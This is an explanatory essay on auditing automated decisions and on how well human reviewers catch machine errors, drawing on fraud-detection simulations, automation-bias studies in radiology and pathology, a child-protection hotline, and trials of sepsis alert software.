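The manager has to choose this allowance because they can't tell from past audits how much fraud has changed since. In one simulation, the true error rate was slightly above the limit, so automation should not have been permitted. With no allowance, the method wrongly permitted it up to 99.96% of the time. This fell to 60.59% with half the correct allowance and to 4.06% with the correct one. Setting the allowance 50% too high almost eliminated wrongful permissions, but it also cut the chance of permitting safe automation from 29.5% to 1.2%.

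No single allowance seems to work for every dataset either. With an allowance of 10% of the limit per period, the method automated 99.2% of cases in a fourth dataset, which contains a million artificial bank account applications. Deng had expected that allowance to stop all automation there.

The datasets contained no decisions by analysts, so the study tested the automated part of the process but not the reviewers. A platform could audit its reviewer's decisions in the same way. Suppose she has lifted 15 of 200 suspensions, all correctly, and the platform investigates a random 50 of the other 185. If 15 shops were honest, she has already restored them all and the audit will find none. If 60 were honest, 45 are still suspended and the audit should find about 12. The auditors would have to investigate actively, since a suspended account makes no further payments.

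### Can a council judge an algorithm?

Boston 25 News reports that Cambridge's city council voted 6–3 in February 2025 for licence plate cameras made by Flock Safety. Later that year, the council voted unanimously to switch them off. Marc McGovern, a councillor who had supported the cameras, said that members had expected an "iron clad" contract that gave the city control of the data. The city then ended the contract because Flock's technicians had installed two more cameras without its knowledge (City of Cambridge, 2025).

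The council could reverse its decision, but it had relied on assurances that it couldn't easily check. Engstrom and Ho doubt that courts or public consultations would do much better. In an Arkansas case about care hours for disabled people, the lawyer challenging the state's algorithm received it as a 21-page printout. The court stopped the state from using the algorithm because officials hadn't told people about the change. It didn't examine whether the algorithm was accurate. Some algorithms also change so often that the version in use differs from the one the public commented on.

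Green's supporters can reply that a council can judge a system without understanding its code. It can ask how many honest people the process harmed, how that compares with the old method, and whether the aim justifies the harm. Amsterdam's councillors requested a technical briefing before they decided, and an outside researcher had advised the city to stop. A council could also approve a system for a limited period and require new results before renewing it.

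### The cost of testing

Many audits are needed even when none of them finds an error. For a single test at 95% confidence, supporting a 2% error limit takes 149 error-free audits, or 299 if the age allowance uses up half the limit. A 0.1% limit with no age allowance takes 2,995. Deng's method has stricter requirements because it tests many cut-offs over many periods.

If an audit costs the platform €40, the same as a review, those samples would cost about €6,000, €12,000 and €120,000. A sample of 149 unflagged accounts would contain at least one fraud about 60% of the time, and the platform would then need a larger one.

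Auditing too few cases can also increase the amount of work left for people. When results for the online payments arrived three days late, auditing 5% of cases left people with 27.0% of all payments to review. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation, while auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. The workload can also peak far above its average. People had to review 46% of card payments on average, but all of them at the busiest times.

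Heavy testing requirements can also keep bad manual systems in place. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes Missouri's food-assistance agency, which stayed with its existing system. The agency had so few staff that applicants often couldn't get the required interview, and it then denied them benefits for not having had one. The paper argues for tests in proportion to the risk, exemptions for small pilots with good safeguards, and more emphasis on checking systems after launch. It notes that the US tax agency already monitors the accuracy of its telephone helpline, whereas state unemployment call centres have no comparable checks.

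### Audits and appeals

A review process can pass its test and still treat some people unfairly. If the test allows up to 5% of suspensions to be wrongful, ten of the platform's 200 suspended shops could be honest, and passing the test would not reopen them.

But appeals do little for people who never file one, and Ho and colleagues argue that they probably do little to make a system more accurate overall. In a federal lawsuit over Michigan's fraud software, the court wouldn't let the plaintiffs sue as a group because their losses differed too much, and only four plaintiffs remained. The case came to depend on the wording of the notices the state had sent them, and it never addressed how the agency could have designed a better system.

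The platform can give every suspended customer an explanation and a right to appeal, and also use random audits to look for errors among those who don't complain. When an appeal or audit uncovers a wrongful suspension, the platform should lift it and search for other shops suspended under the same rule. It can't save money by counting appeals as audits, though, because customers who appeal aren't a random sample.

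## Do reviewers catch the errors?

On the payment platform, suspending accounts immediately is better than the best waiting policy only if the reviewer catches at least 67% of the wrongful suspensions, or 81% if she also reinstates some fraudsters. In studies of radiologists reading mammograms, the measures closest to a catch rate are all below 50%. Child-protection hotline staff seem to have done better, and they had evidence that the machine lacked.

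### The child-protection hotline

The hotline staff whom Green mentioned as an exception work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used a program that turns hundreds of items from public records into a risk score between 1 and 20. The program estimates each child's chance of removal from home and of another report to the hotline, and displays the highest score. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the report gets a "mandatory" label, and a worker who wants to close it without an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

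Some of the scores were wrong, mainly because faulty database queries returned zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

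Staff paid attention to the program. Among reports that deserved the label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the share for all reports stayed at about 45%. But they followed the label less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all labeled reports and 57% of those labeled by mistake. The gap between correctly and mistakenly labeled reports is wider than this, because the 66% includes the mistaken labels.

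Staff were better at catching errors when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of these cases with scores that were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. When scores were too high, staff treated the reports clearly differently from correctly scored ones only at the top of the scale.

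The staff had information independent of the faulty score, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the values the program had read as zero were still correct. They had also done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they couldn't test it because they were studying past decisions and couldn't take the records away from some workers. They also couldn't tell whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

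The study doesn't give a catch rate either. It counts a score as "wrong" if it differs from what the program should have displayed, whether or not it was wrong about the child. A family with a mistaken mandatory label may still have needed a visit, so the 57% aren't all errors. The county also learned little about the families it never visited. And staff may have acted on something alarming they heard on the phone, without noticing anything odd about the scores.

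That last possibility would still protect children, but it wouldn't get the program repaired. The program displayed only a score, without the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying those values might have exposed the fault, or might have led staff to trust them and stop opening the original records.

### Students and radiologists

Reviewers did much worse in an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, the researchers Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova explain that the students predicted other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers had matched the two estimates almost exactly. Some students could adjust the estimate, while others had to accept it.

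Students who could adjust the estimates were less likely to change ones with large errors than ones with small errors, and changed them by less when they did. Their adjustments made the estimates slightly less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

This odd finding has a plausible explanation. An estimate is far off when someone's result doesn't fit their profile, for example when a student with poor marks does brilliantly. The profile misleads the reviewer as well as the model, so the worst estimates can look reasonable. The reviewers here were students predicting strangers' marks. Unlike hotline workers, they had no call to listen to and no records to open, and they had much less at stake.

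Professional experience doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

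| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate. Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

It's harder to say how much of this the suggestions caused. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI, so many radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the suggestions came from a simulated system and cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice. Another mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, provides a rough comparison. Radiologists were right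 78% of the time with correct suggestions, 28% with incorrect ones and 61% when they didn't consult the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were wrong 70% of the time, so encouraging them to disagree more often wouldn't necessarily have helped.

The British study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with unaided reading that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (about ten) without AI and 39% (about five or six) with it.

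On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the same readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. The marks came with scores from 10 to 100, and low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which the AI marked three areas of a healthy breast X-ray with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and two did with it.

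The study had ten readers and one AI system, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. Every reader had also seen the cases before using the AI, because the order was fixed. But practice would normally help readers find cancers, so the order is unlikely to explain the drop from 71% to 39%. Other experiments found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their unaided level. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

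Review would probably affect false alarms and misses differently on the payment platform too. An analyst who audits unflagged accounts, knowing the check cleared them, is like a reader looking at a cancer the AI didn't mark. The platform could hide the check's result from her during audits.

### Starting from the machine's answer

Automation bias leads reviewers to make two kinds of mistake. They accept a wrong suggestion (an error of commission), or they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission), as the British readers did with the missed cancers.

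Part of the explanation may be anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees. Researchers measure the pull of advice with a simple ratio:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. For example, if a pathologist first estimates that 35% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 10% and settles on 22.5%, the weight is 0.5.

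Splitting the difference is often sensible, since a weight of 0.5 is roughly right when the advice is independent of her own estimate and about as good. But some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable. If her original 35% was correct, the compromise has wrongly put the sample below that threshold.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts. Each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

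The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of the 25% line, and they were right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

Those 38 mistakes are 7% of the 560 assessments. That figure can't be used to work out how often reviewers catch the AI's errors, because the AI was right in many of the assessments. Some of the 38 may also be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often experts change their minds anyway.

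There were 19 such mistakes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown made them larger, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. It also raised the average weight on the AI's estimate from 0.48 to 0.54. With so few mistakes, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in their frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a ten-second countdown is a poor imitation of a long queue.

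Two papers offer some support for the Dutch regulator's suggestion that reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection regulator, discusses an experiment in which the quality of advice affected doctors' diagnoses equally whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a person. She suggests that the advice may have influenced the doctors because they had not yet formed their own view, not because they were deferring to a machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that check software for security flaws, cites research in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance on AI.

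This would be harder for the payment platform than for a hospital. The platform's reviewer sees only flagged accounts, so she knows the machine's answer as soon as a case reaches her. She could form an independent view only if the platform also sent her enough unflagged accounts to make her unsure whether a given case had been flagged.

### Confident reviewers

A reviewer's confidence doesn't reliably show whether she has checked properly. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who had more experience or were more confident without AI relied on it slightly less. But seeing the AI's estimate raised experts' confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A platform that asked its reviewer how sure she was might get the highest scores in cases where she had simply agreed with the automated check.

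Advice can also make a good judgement worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays from 324 patients. Depending on the round, the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, because it helped those who were unsure and made those who were already confident less accurate. Uncertain predictions from the AI also reduced accuracy.

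According to the model that best fit their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray, and this second mistake matters more for early decisions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can fix these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

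### Effort and rare errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If a platform lets reviewers confirm a suspension with one click but makes them fill in a form to lift it, they will probably correct fewer wrong suspensions.

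Explanations help reviewers catch errors only under certain conditions. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. A reviewer can easily check "three payments from a new country" against the record, but not a list of 40 weighted risk factors.

Reviewers also have difficulty catching rare errors. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is less common. He put the rate of disease in North American breast screening at about 0.4%, and said that even if software removed half the cases, the rate among the rest would reach only 0.8%. In the British study, by contrast, two-thirds of the cases were cancers.

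The experiments may make reviewers look better than they would be in ordinary work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which gave attentive radiologists many chances to become suspicious. The payment platform's queue has the same error rate. If the platform improved its check until only four of 200 flagged accounts were honest, the reviewer might catch a smaller share of them. Uneventful work also makes it hard to stay alert. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles and can't keep their mind from wandering.

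### The same record or new facts

All these problems can affect any automated decision. Early decisions are also harder to check because the fact that would expose a mistake may not exist yet.

Suppose that 15 of the platform's 60 false alarms come from mistakes that are visible in the first-hour record, such as a misread amount or a mix-up between two shops. A careful reviewer who has only that record can check the machine's reasoning and will catch those 15, or 25% of the false alarms. She can't catch more by trying harder, because at that point the other 45 honest shops look exactly like 140 fraudulent ones. If she lifted suspensions at random within that group, she would restore about three fraudsters for every honest shop.

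A reviewer who has facts the machine didn't have, such as further payments or the shopkeeper's explanation, can also check the conclusion. Those facts can come later or just from a different source.

The mistake that Agarwal and colleagues found makes a review of the same record look more useful than it is. The machine's flag means a 70% chance of fraud. If the reviewer finds the record suspicious and treats her reading as separate evidence that doubles the odds of fraud, she will put the chance at 82%. But if the same odd payment led to both the flag and her suspicion, the chance is still about 70%. A phone call that gives the right answer 95% of the time would raise the chance to 98% if it suggested fraud and lower it to 11% if it suggested an honest customer.

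The most direct test of the distinction is an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, published in the *European Journal of Information Systems* in 2025. They asked people to estimate the prices of 15 American houses. An AI had estimated the same prices from each house's address, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI never had. Everyone made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. After exclusions, 101 people remained.

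| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person after seeing the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

People who had only the AI's data improved on its estimates by about 2%, which could be chance. Those who also had the photograph improved on them by 9%, a clear difference, even though they did worse than the AI when working alone. A reviewer can therefore be useful without being better than the AI overall, if she has information it lacks.

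The chest X-ray experiment supports this, using professionals and a more serious task. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by only 4%. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers defined the right answer. They used the combined opinion of five specialists who had also read the history, which put radiologists without it at a disadvantage.

The machine can also be designed around what the reviewer knows. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a hiring game in which only the algorithm saw an applicant's personality type and only the participant saw the role to fill. Participants made better choices with recommendations that took account of their private information than with the algorithm's ordinary best predictions. Their choices were also better than those made by the algorithm alone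 or by people alone. The payment platform's check could similarly show the reviewer which missing fact would matter most, such as whether the shopkeeper is abroad.

The hotline and the student experiment fit the same pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The British mammography study complicates the pattern. The median reader, working without AI, found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, despite having no information that the AI lacked. A second reading of the same data can therefore catch many errors if the person reads it differently from the machine and doesn't see the machine's answer first. But those cancers were visible in the image, whereas a reviewer can't find a payment in the record before the customer has made it.

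Few of these studies follow a decision as information arrives. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions given to doctors while they were still questioning a simulated patient. It notes that most earlier randomised studies used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Some experiments leave out even the background that professionals normally have. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists read animal X-rays without the animals' histories, and the researchers acknowledge that having the histories might have changed how the radiologists behaved.

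New evidence also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed tasks carried out by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the original error appeared before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The figures don't carry over to human reviewers, because the agents were software and the sample contained only failures. But a platform could make the same mistake if it kept collecting payment data on suspended or restricted accounts and never sent it to the person who could lift the restriction.

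There is fairly good evidence that new facts make reviewers more useful, but much weaker evidence on how much they help. None of these studies reports what share of errors reviewers catch in the same early decisions with and without the new facts.

### A test in a real queue

The payment platform could measure this by planting known errors among its reviewer's ordinary cases. It would take old accounts whose outcomes it has settled, change the names and add them to the queue a few at a time. For a random half, the reviewer would see only the first hour's record. For the other half, she could also see the next six hours of payments and phone the shop, with a colleague answering as the shop from the notes of the original investigation. She would know that the platform sometimes plants cases but not which ones.

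The planted accounts should include frauds as well as honest shops, in the usual proportions. If all of them were honest, a reviewer who lifted every suspension would score 100%. The platform should also record the length of the queue and the time the reviewer spent on each case, since a catch rate measured on a quiet day may not hold during a wave of fraud.

With 50 honest shops in each half, a measured catch rate of 67% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 67% from 81% reliably. With 200 honest shops in each half, the margin would be about 6.5 points. Since 30% of flagged accounts are honest, reaching 200 would require planting about 670 accounts in each half. At €40 a review, the test would cost around €53,000, spread over as many months as the reviewers need.

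A colleague reading from notes may be easier to judge than a nervous shopkeeper or a practised thief. The platform could check for this with a smaller test on live suspensions. Reviewers would decide a random half of the cases from the record alone and the other half after a call, and investigators would later establish the truth about every case. The platform would also have to phone customers in the first group as soon as the reviewer had recorded her decision, so that honest ones didn't lose a day's trade to the experiment.

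## Does acting earlier improve results? Evidence from sepsis alerts

The payment platform's loss of €20 for every hour it waits on a flagged account is an assumed figure. Hospitals have tried to measure how much deciding earlier helps, and their best-studied case is software that warns of sepsis.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Doctors try to start antibiotics and intravenous fluids early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality, while CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* says an hour's delay can cut survival by 8%. Such figures usually come from comparing patients treated sooner with patients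 treated later, and the two groups can differ in other ways.

Sepsis is also easy to miss at first, because fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses. Doctors can't treat everyone who might have it, because unnecessary antibiotics can cause harm too, such as a serious gut infection with the bacterium *C. difficile*.

Many American hospitals use a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears in the patient's record. A nurse or doctor then examines the patient and either confirms the suspicion and orders treatment or dismisses the alert. The clinician is therefore reviewing an early decision by the software, and the patient gets no antibiotics until she approves. She can also see and question the patient,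 which gives her information the software lacks.

### Epic's first model and the doctors' own suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. About 5% of the patients developed sepsis. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave a higher score to a random patient who developed sepsis than to a random patient who didn't. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance.

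They calculated this three times, using fewer of the model's scores each time. The alerts in the table are scores of six or more, which was the hospital's threshold.

| Scores included | Ranking accuracy | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

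In the last row, the model was no better than chance. The hospital could have matched its 5% by flagging patients at random.

The signs that a clinician had recognized sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate in the blood can rise when organs are failing). In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. A prediction based on the patient's record can therefore reflect what the doctor already thinks. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), noting that patients don't get blood cultures or antibiotics until they start to show symptoms.

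Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at two o'clock, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Epic's first model used antibiotics as a predictor, so the patient's next score rises and an alert appears at 2:20. At three o'clock the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. The model is credited with predicting sepsis 40 minutes in advance, but the doctor had suspected it 20 minutes before the alert and learned nothing from it. A fraud check would have the same fault if its score went up whenever an analyst opened a customer's file.

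The results for different types of order support this explanation. Ranking accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before a blood culture order, but only to 0.61 when they counted only scores from before an order for fluids. Doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Less data is also available early in a stay. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of recognition, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts. Its accuracy also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the shortage of early data may explain more than half of Epic's decline.

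An alert like this can mislead a doctor who treats it as a second opinion, because she is then counting her own suspicion twice. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made the same mistake.

The Michigan test may be slightly too strict, because clinicians can place an order without having recognised sepsis. American quality rules reward hospitals for treating sepsis early, which probably encourages some precautionary tests. Even so, the hospital had little reason to think the model was finding patients its staff had overlooked.

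### The newer version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

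The second version's ranking accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The Michigan result for the first version therefore doesn't apply to the second. When the second version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the health system.

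Most alerts were still false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The model also gives no usable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whom both the doctor and the model overlooked would not appear as a miss. Clinicians could also see the alerts, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it look correct. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't change after the hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

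Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by testing the model at three hospitals near Boston while it ran silently. They judged a version without local training in two ways.

The first analysis used one score per patient, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. Ranking accuracy was 0.86, and there were about six false alarms for each correct alert. This method makes the model look better than it is, because it ignores false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay.

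They then went through each stay hour by hour, checking whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. Accuracy fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alarms for each correct alert. This test is closer to a nurse's experience, because she has to respond to each alert without knowing how the stay will end. Wong and colleagues also judged each score separately, over a 12-hour horizon, and found higher accuracy, between 0.75 and 0.85, perhaps because their hospitals had trained the model locally.

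Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff interruptions. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one lowered accuracy to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later, correct alert.

### Before and after an alert goes live

None of these figures measure whether patients did better. A 2026 study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared one health system before and after its clinicians could see the Epic model's alerts, which became visible in August 2024. The study followed 14,254 hospital stays from then until late December and used 86,884 earlier stays to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

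| Outcome | Expected without alerts | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Antibiotic use | 47.04% | 43.52% |

The fall in deaths equals a third of all expected deaths, which is too large to attribute easily to the alerts. If sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths there, as it does nationally, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. Recorded sepsis also became less common, so the later patients may have been healthier to begin with. The study had no comparison hospital without visible alerts over the same four months, so it is unclear whether deaths were falling anyway.

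Other before-and-after studies have the same weakness. Physician's Weekly reports that the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER, a deep learning model. An effect of that size is more believable, but hospitals often introduce an alert together with training and new procedures. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, warns that such comparisons can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

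### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN, the largest randomised test in this literature, used a rule that needs no machine learning. The trial, published in JAMA in 2025, covered 60,055 admissions to 43 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The researchers had randomised 45 wards but excluded two. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The rule doesn't use test orders, so it is much less exposed to the problem Kamran and colleagues found.

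*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes how the alerts worked. A message popped up in the patient's record and on a device that the ward's charge nurse carried. The nurse notified a doctor, who assessed the patient. The hospitals aimed for the nurse to acknowledge the alert within 15 minutes and the doctor within 30. Managers could see on a dashboard how each ward was doing.

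The trial used a stepped-wedge design, which suits hospitals that want to introduce a system everywhere eventually. All the wards started with the alerts hidden. About every two months, the researchers turned them on in another five wards, in random order, until every ward had them. In wards still waiting, the software kept recording alerts that nobody was meant to see.

The software flagged 14.6% of patients on wards where staff could see the alerts and 17.6% on wards where they couldn't, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. Staff responded to the alerts. An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews reports that 14.4% of flagged patients got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alerts, compared with 6.8% when they couldn't. For lactate tests, the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%.

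After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). But the raw death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without.

### Why the two death rates differ

In a stepped-wedge trial, patients who receive the intervention mostly enter later than those who don't. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so its later patients arrived during the pandemic. Patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely than the others to have COVID-19 on admission (11.8% versus 5.2%) and to have weakened immune systems.

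This can hide a benefit. Suppose that 3% of patients without alerts die in the early period and 4% in the late period, and that alerts cut the risk of death by 15% in both periods.

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early period | 240 deaths in 8,000 (3.0%) | 51 deaths in 2,000 (2.55%) |
| Late period | 80 deaths in 2,000 (4.0%) | 272 deaths in 8,000 (3.4%) |
| Total | 320 deaths in 10,000 (3.2%) | 323 deaths in 10,000 (3.2%) |

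The totals are nearly equal because most patients with alerts came from the more dangerous period. A fair analysis compares patients from the same period. Before the trial ended, Arabi and colleagues had planned to adjust for time, hospital and COVID-19 wards.

In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a sceptical doctor calls the trial's benefit minuscule. He acknowledges that the patients changed over time and that the researchers had to adjust for it, but he bases his judgement on the raw difference. That seems wrong, because the raw difference mixes the effect of the alerts with the effect of the pandemic. His better point is that the trial counted anyone discharged before day 90 as alive, so it missed deaths at home.

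The adjusted result also deserves some doubt because the effect is surprisingly large. Critical Care Reviews reports one death avoided for every 206 admissions screened. About 30 of those 206 patients would trigger an alert. The hospitals' records from before the trial show that about 8% of such patients died, or two or three in 30. To avoid one death, the alerts would have had to prevent about 40% of the deaths among flagged patients, yet only about two more in 30 got fluids promptly. Alerts may also have sped up treatment that patients would have received anyway, and the hospitals trained their staff at the same time. Still, part of the effect may come from an imperfect correction for the pandemic.

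The other outcomes were mixed. With visible alerts, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. But patients had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for collapse, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of a *C. difficile* infection. Extra antibiotics could explain the increase in *C. difficile* infections. Admissions to intensive care didn't clearly change.

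SCREEN is still the best evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives. But it tested the alerts together with training, dashboards and response targets, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from earlier warning.

### Prompt responses to TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts clinicians to evaluate a patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the others.

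This may not show that a quick review saves lives, because nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly or slowly. A doctor can confirm an alert within minutes when the case is obvious or she has already ordered the tests. She may take hours when the ward is full, the patient is frail or the symptoms are confusing, and such patients might die more often however fast she responds.

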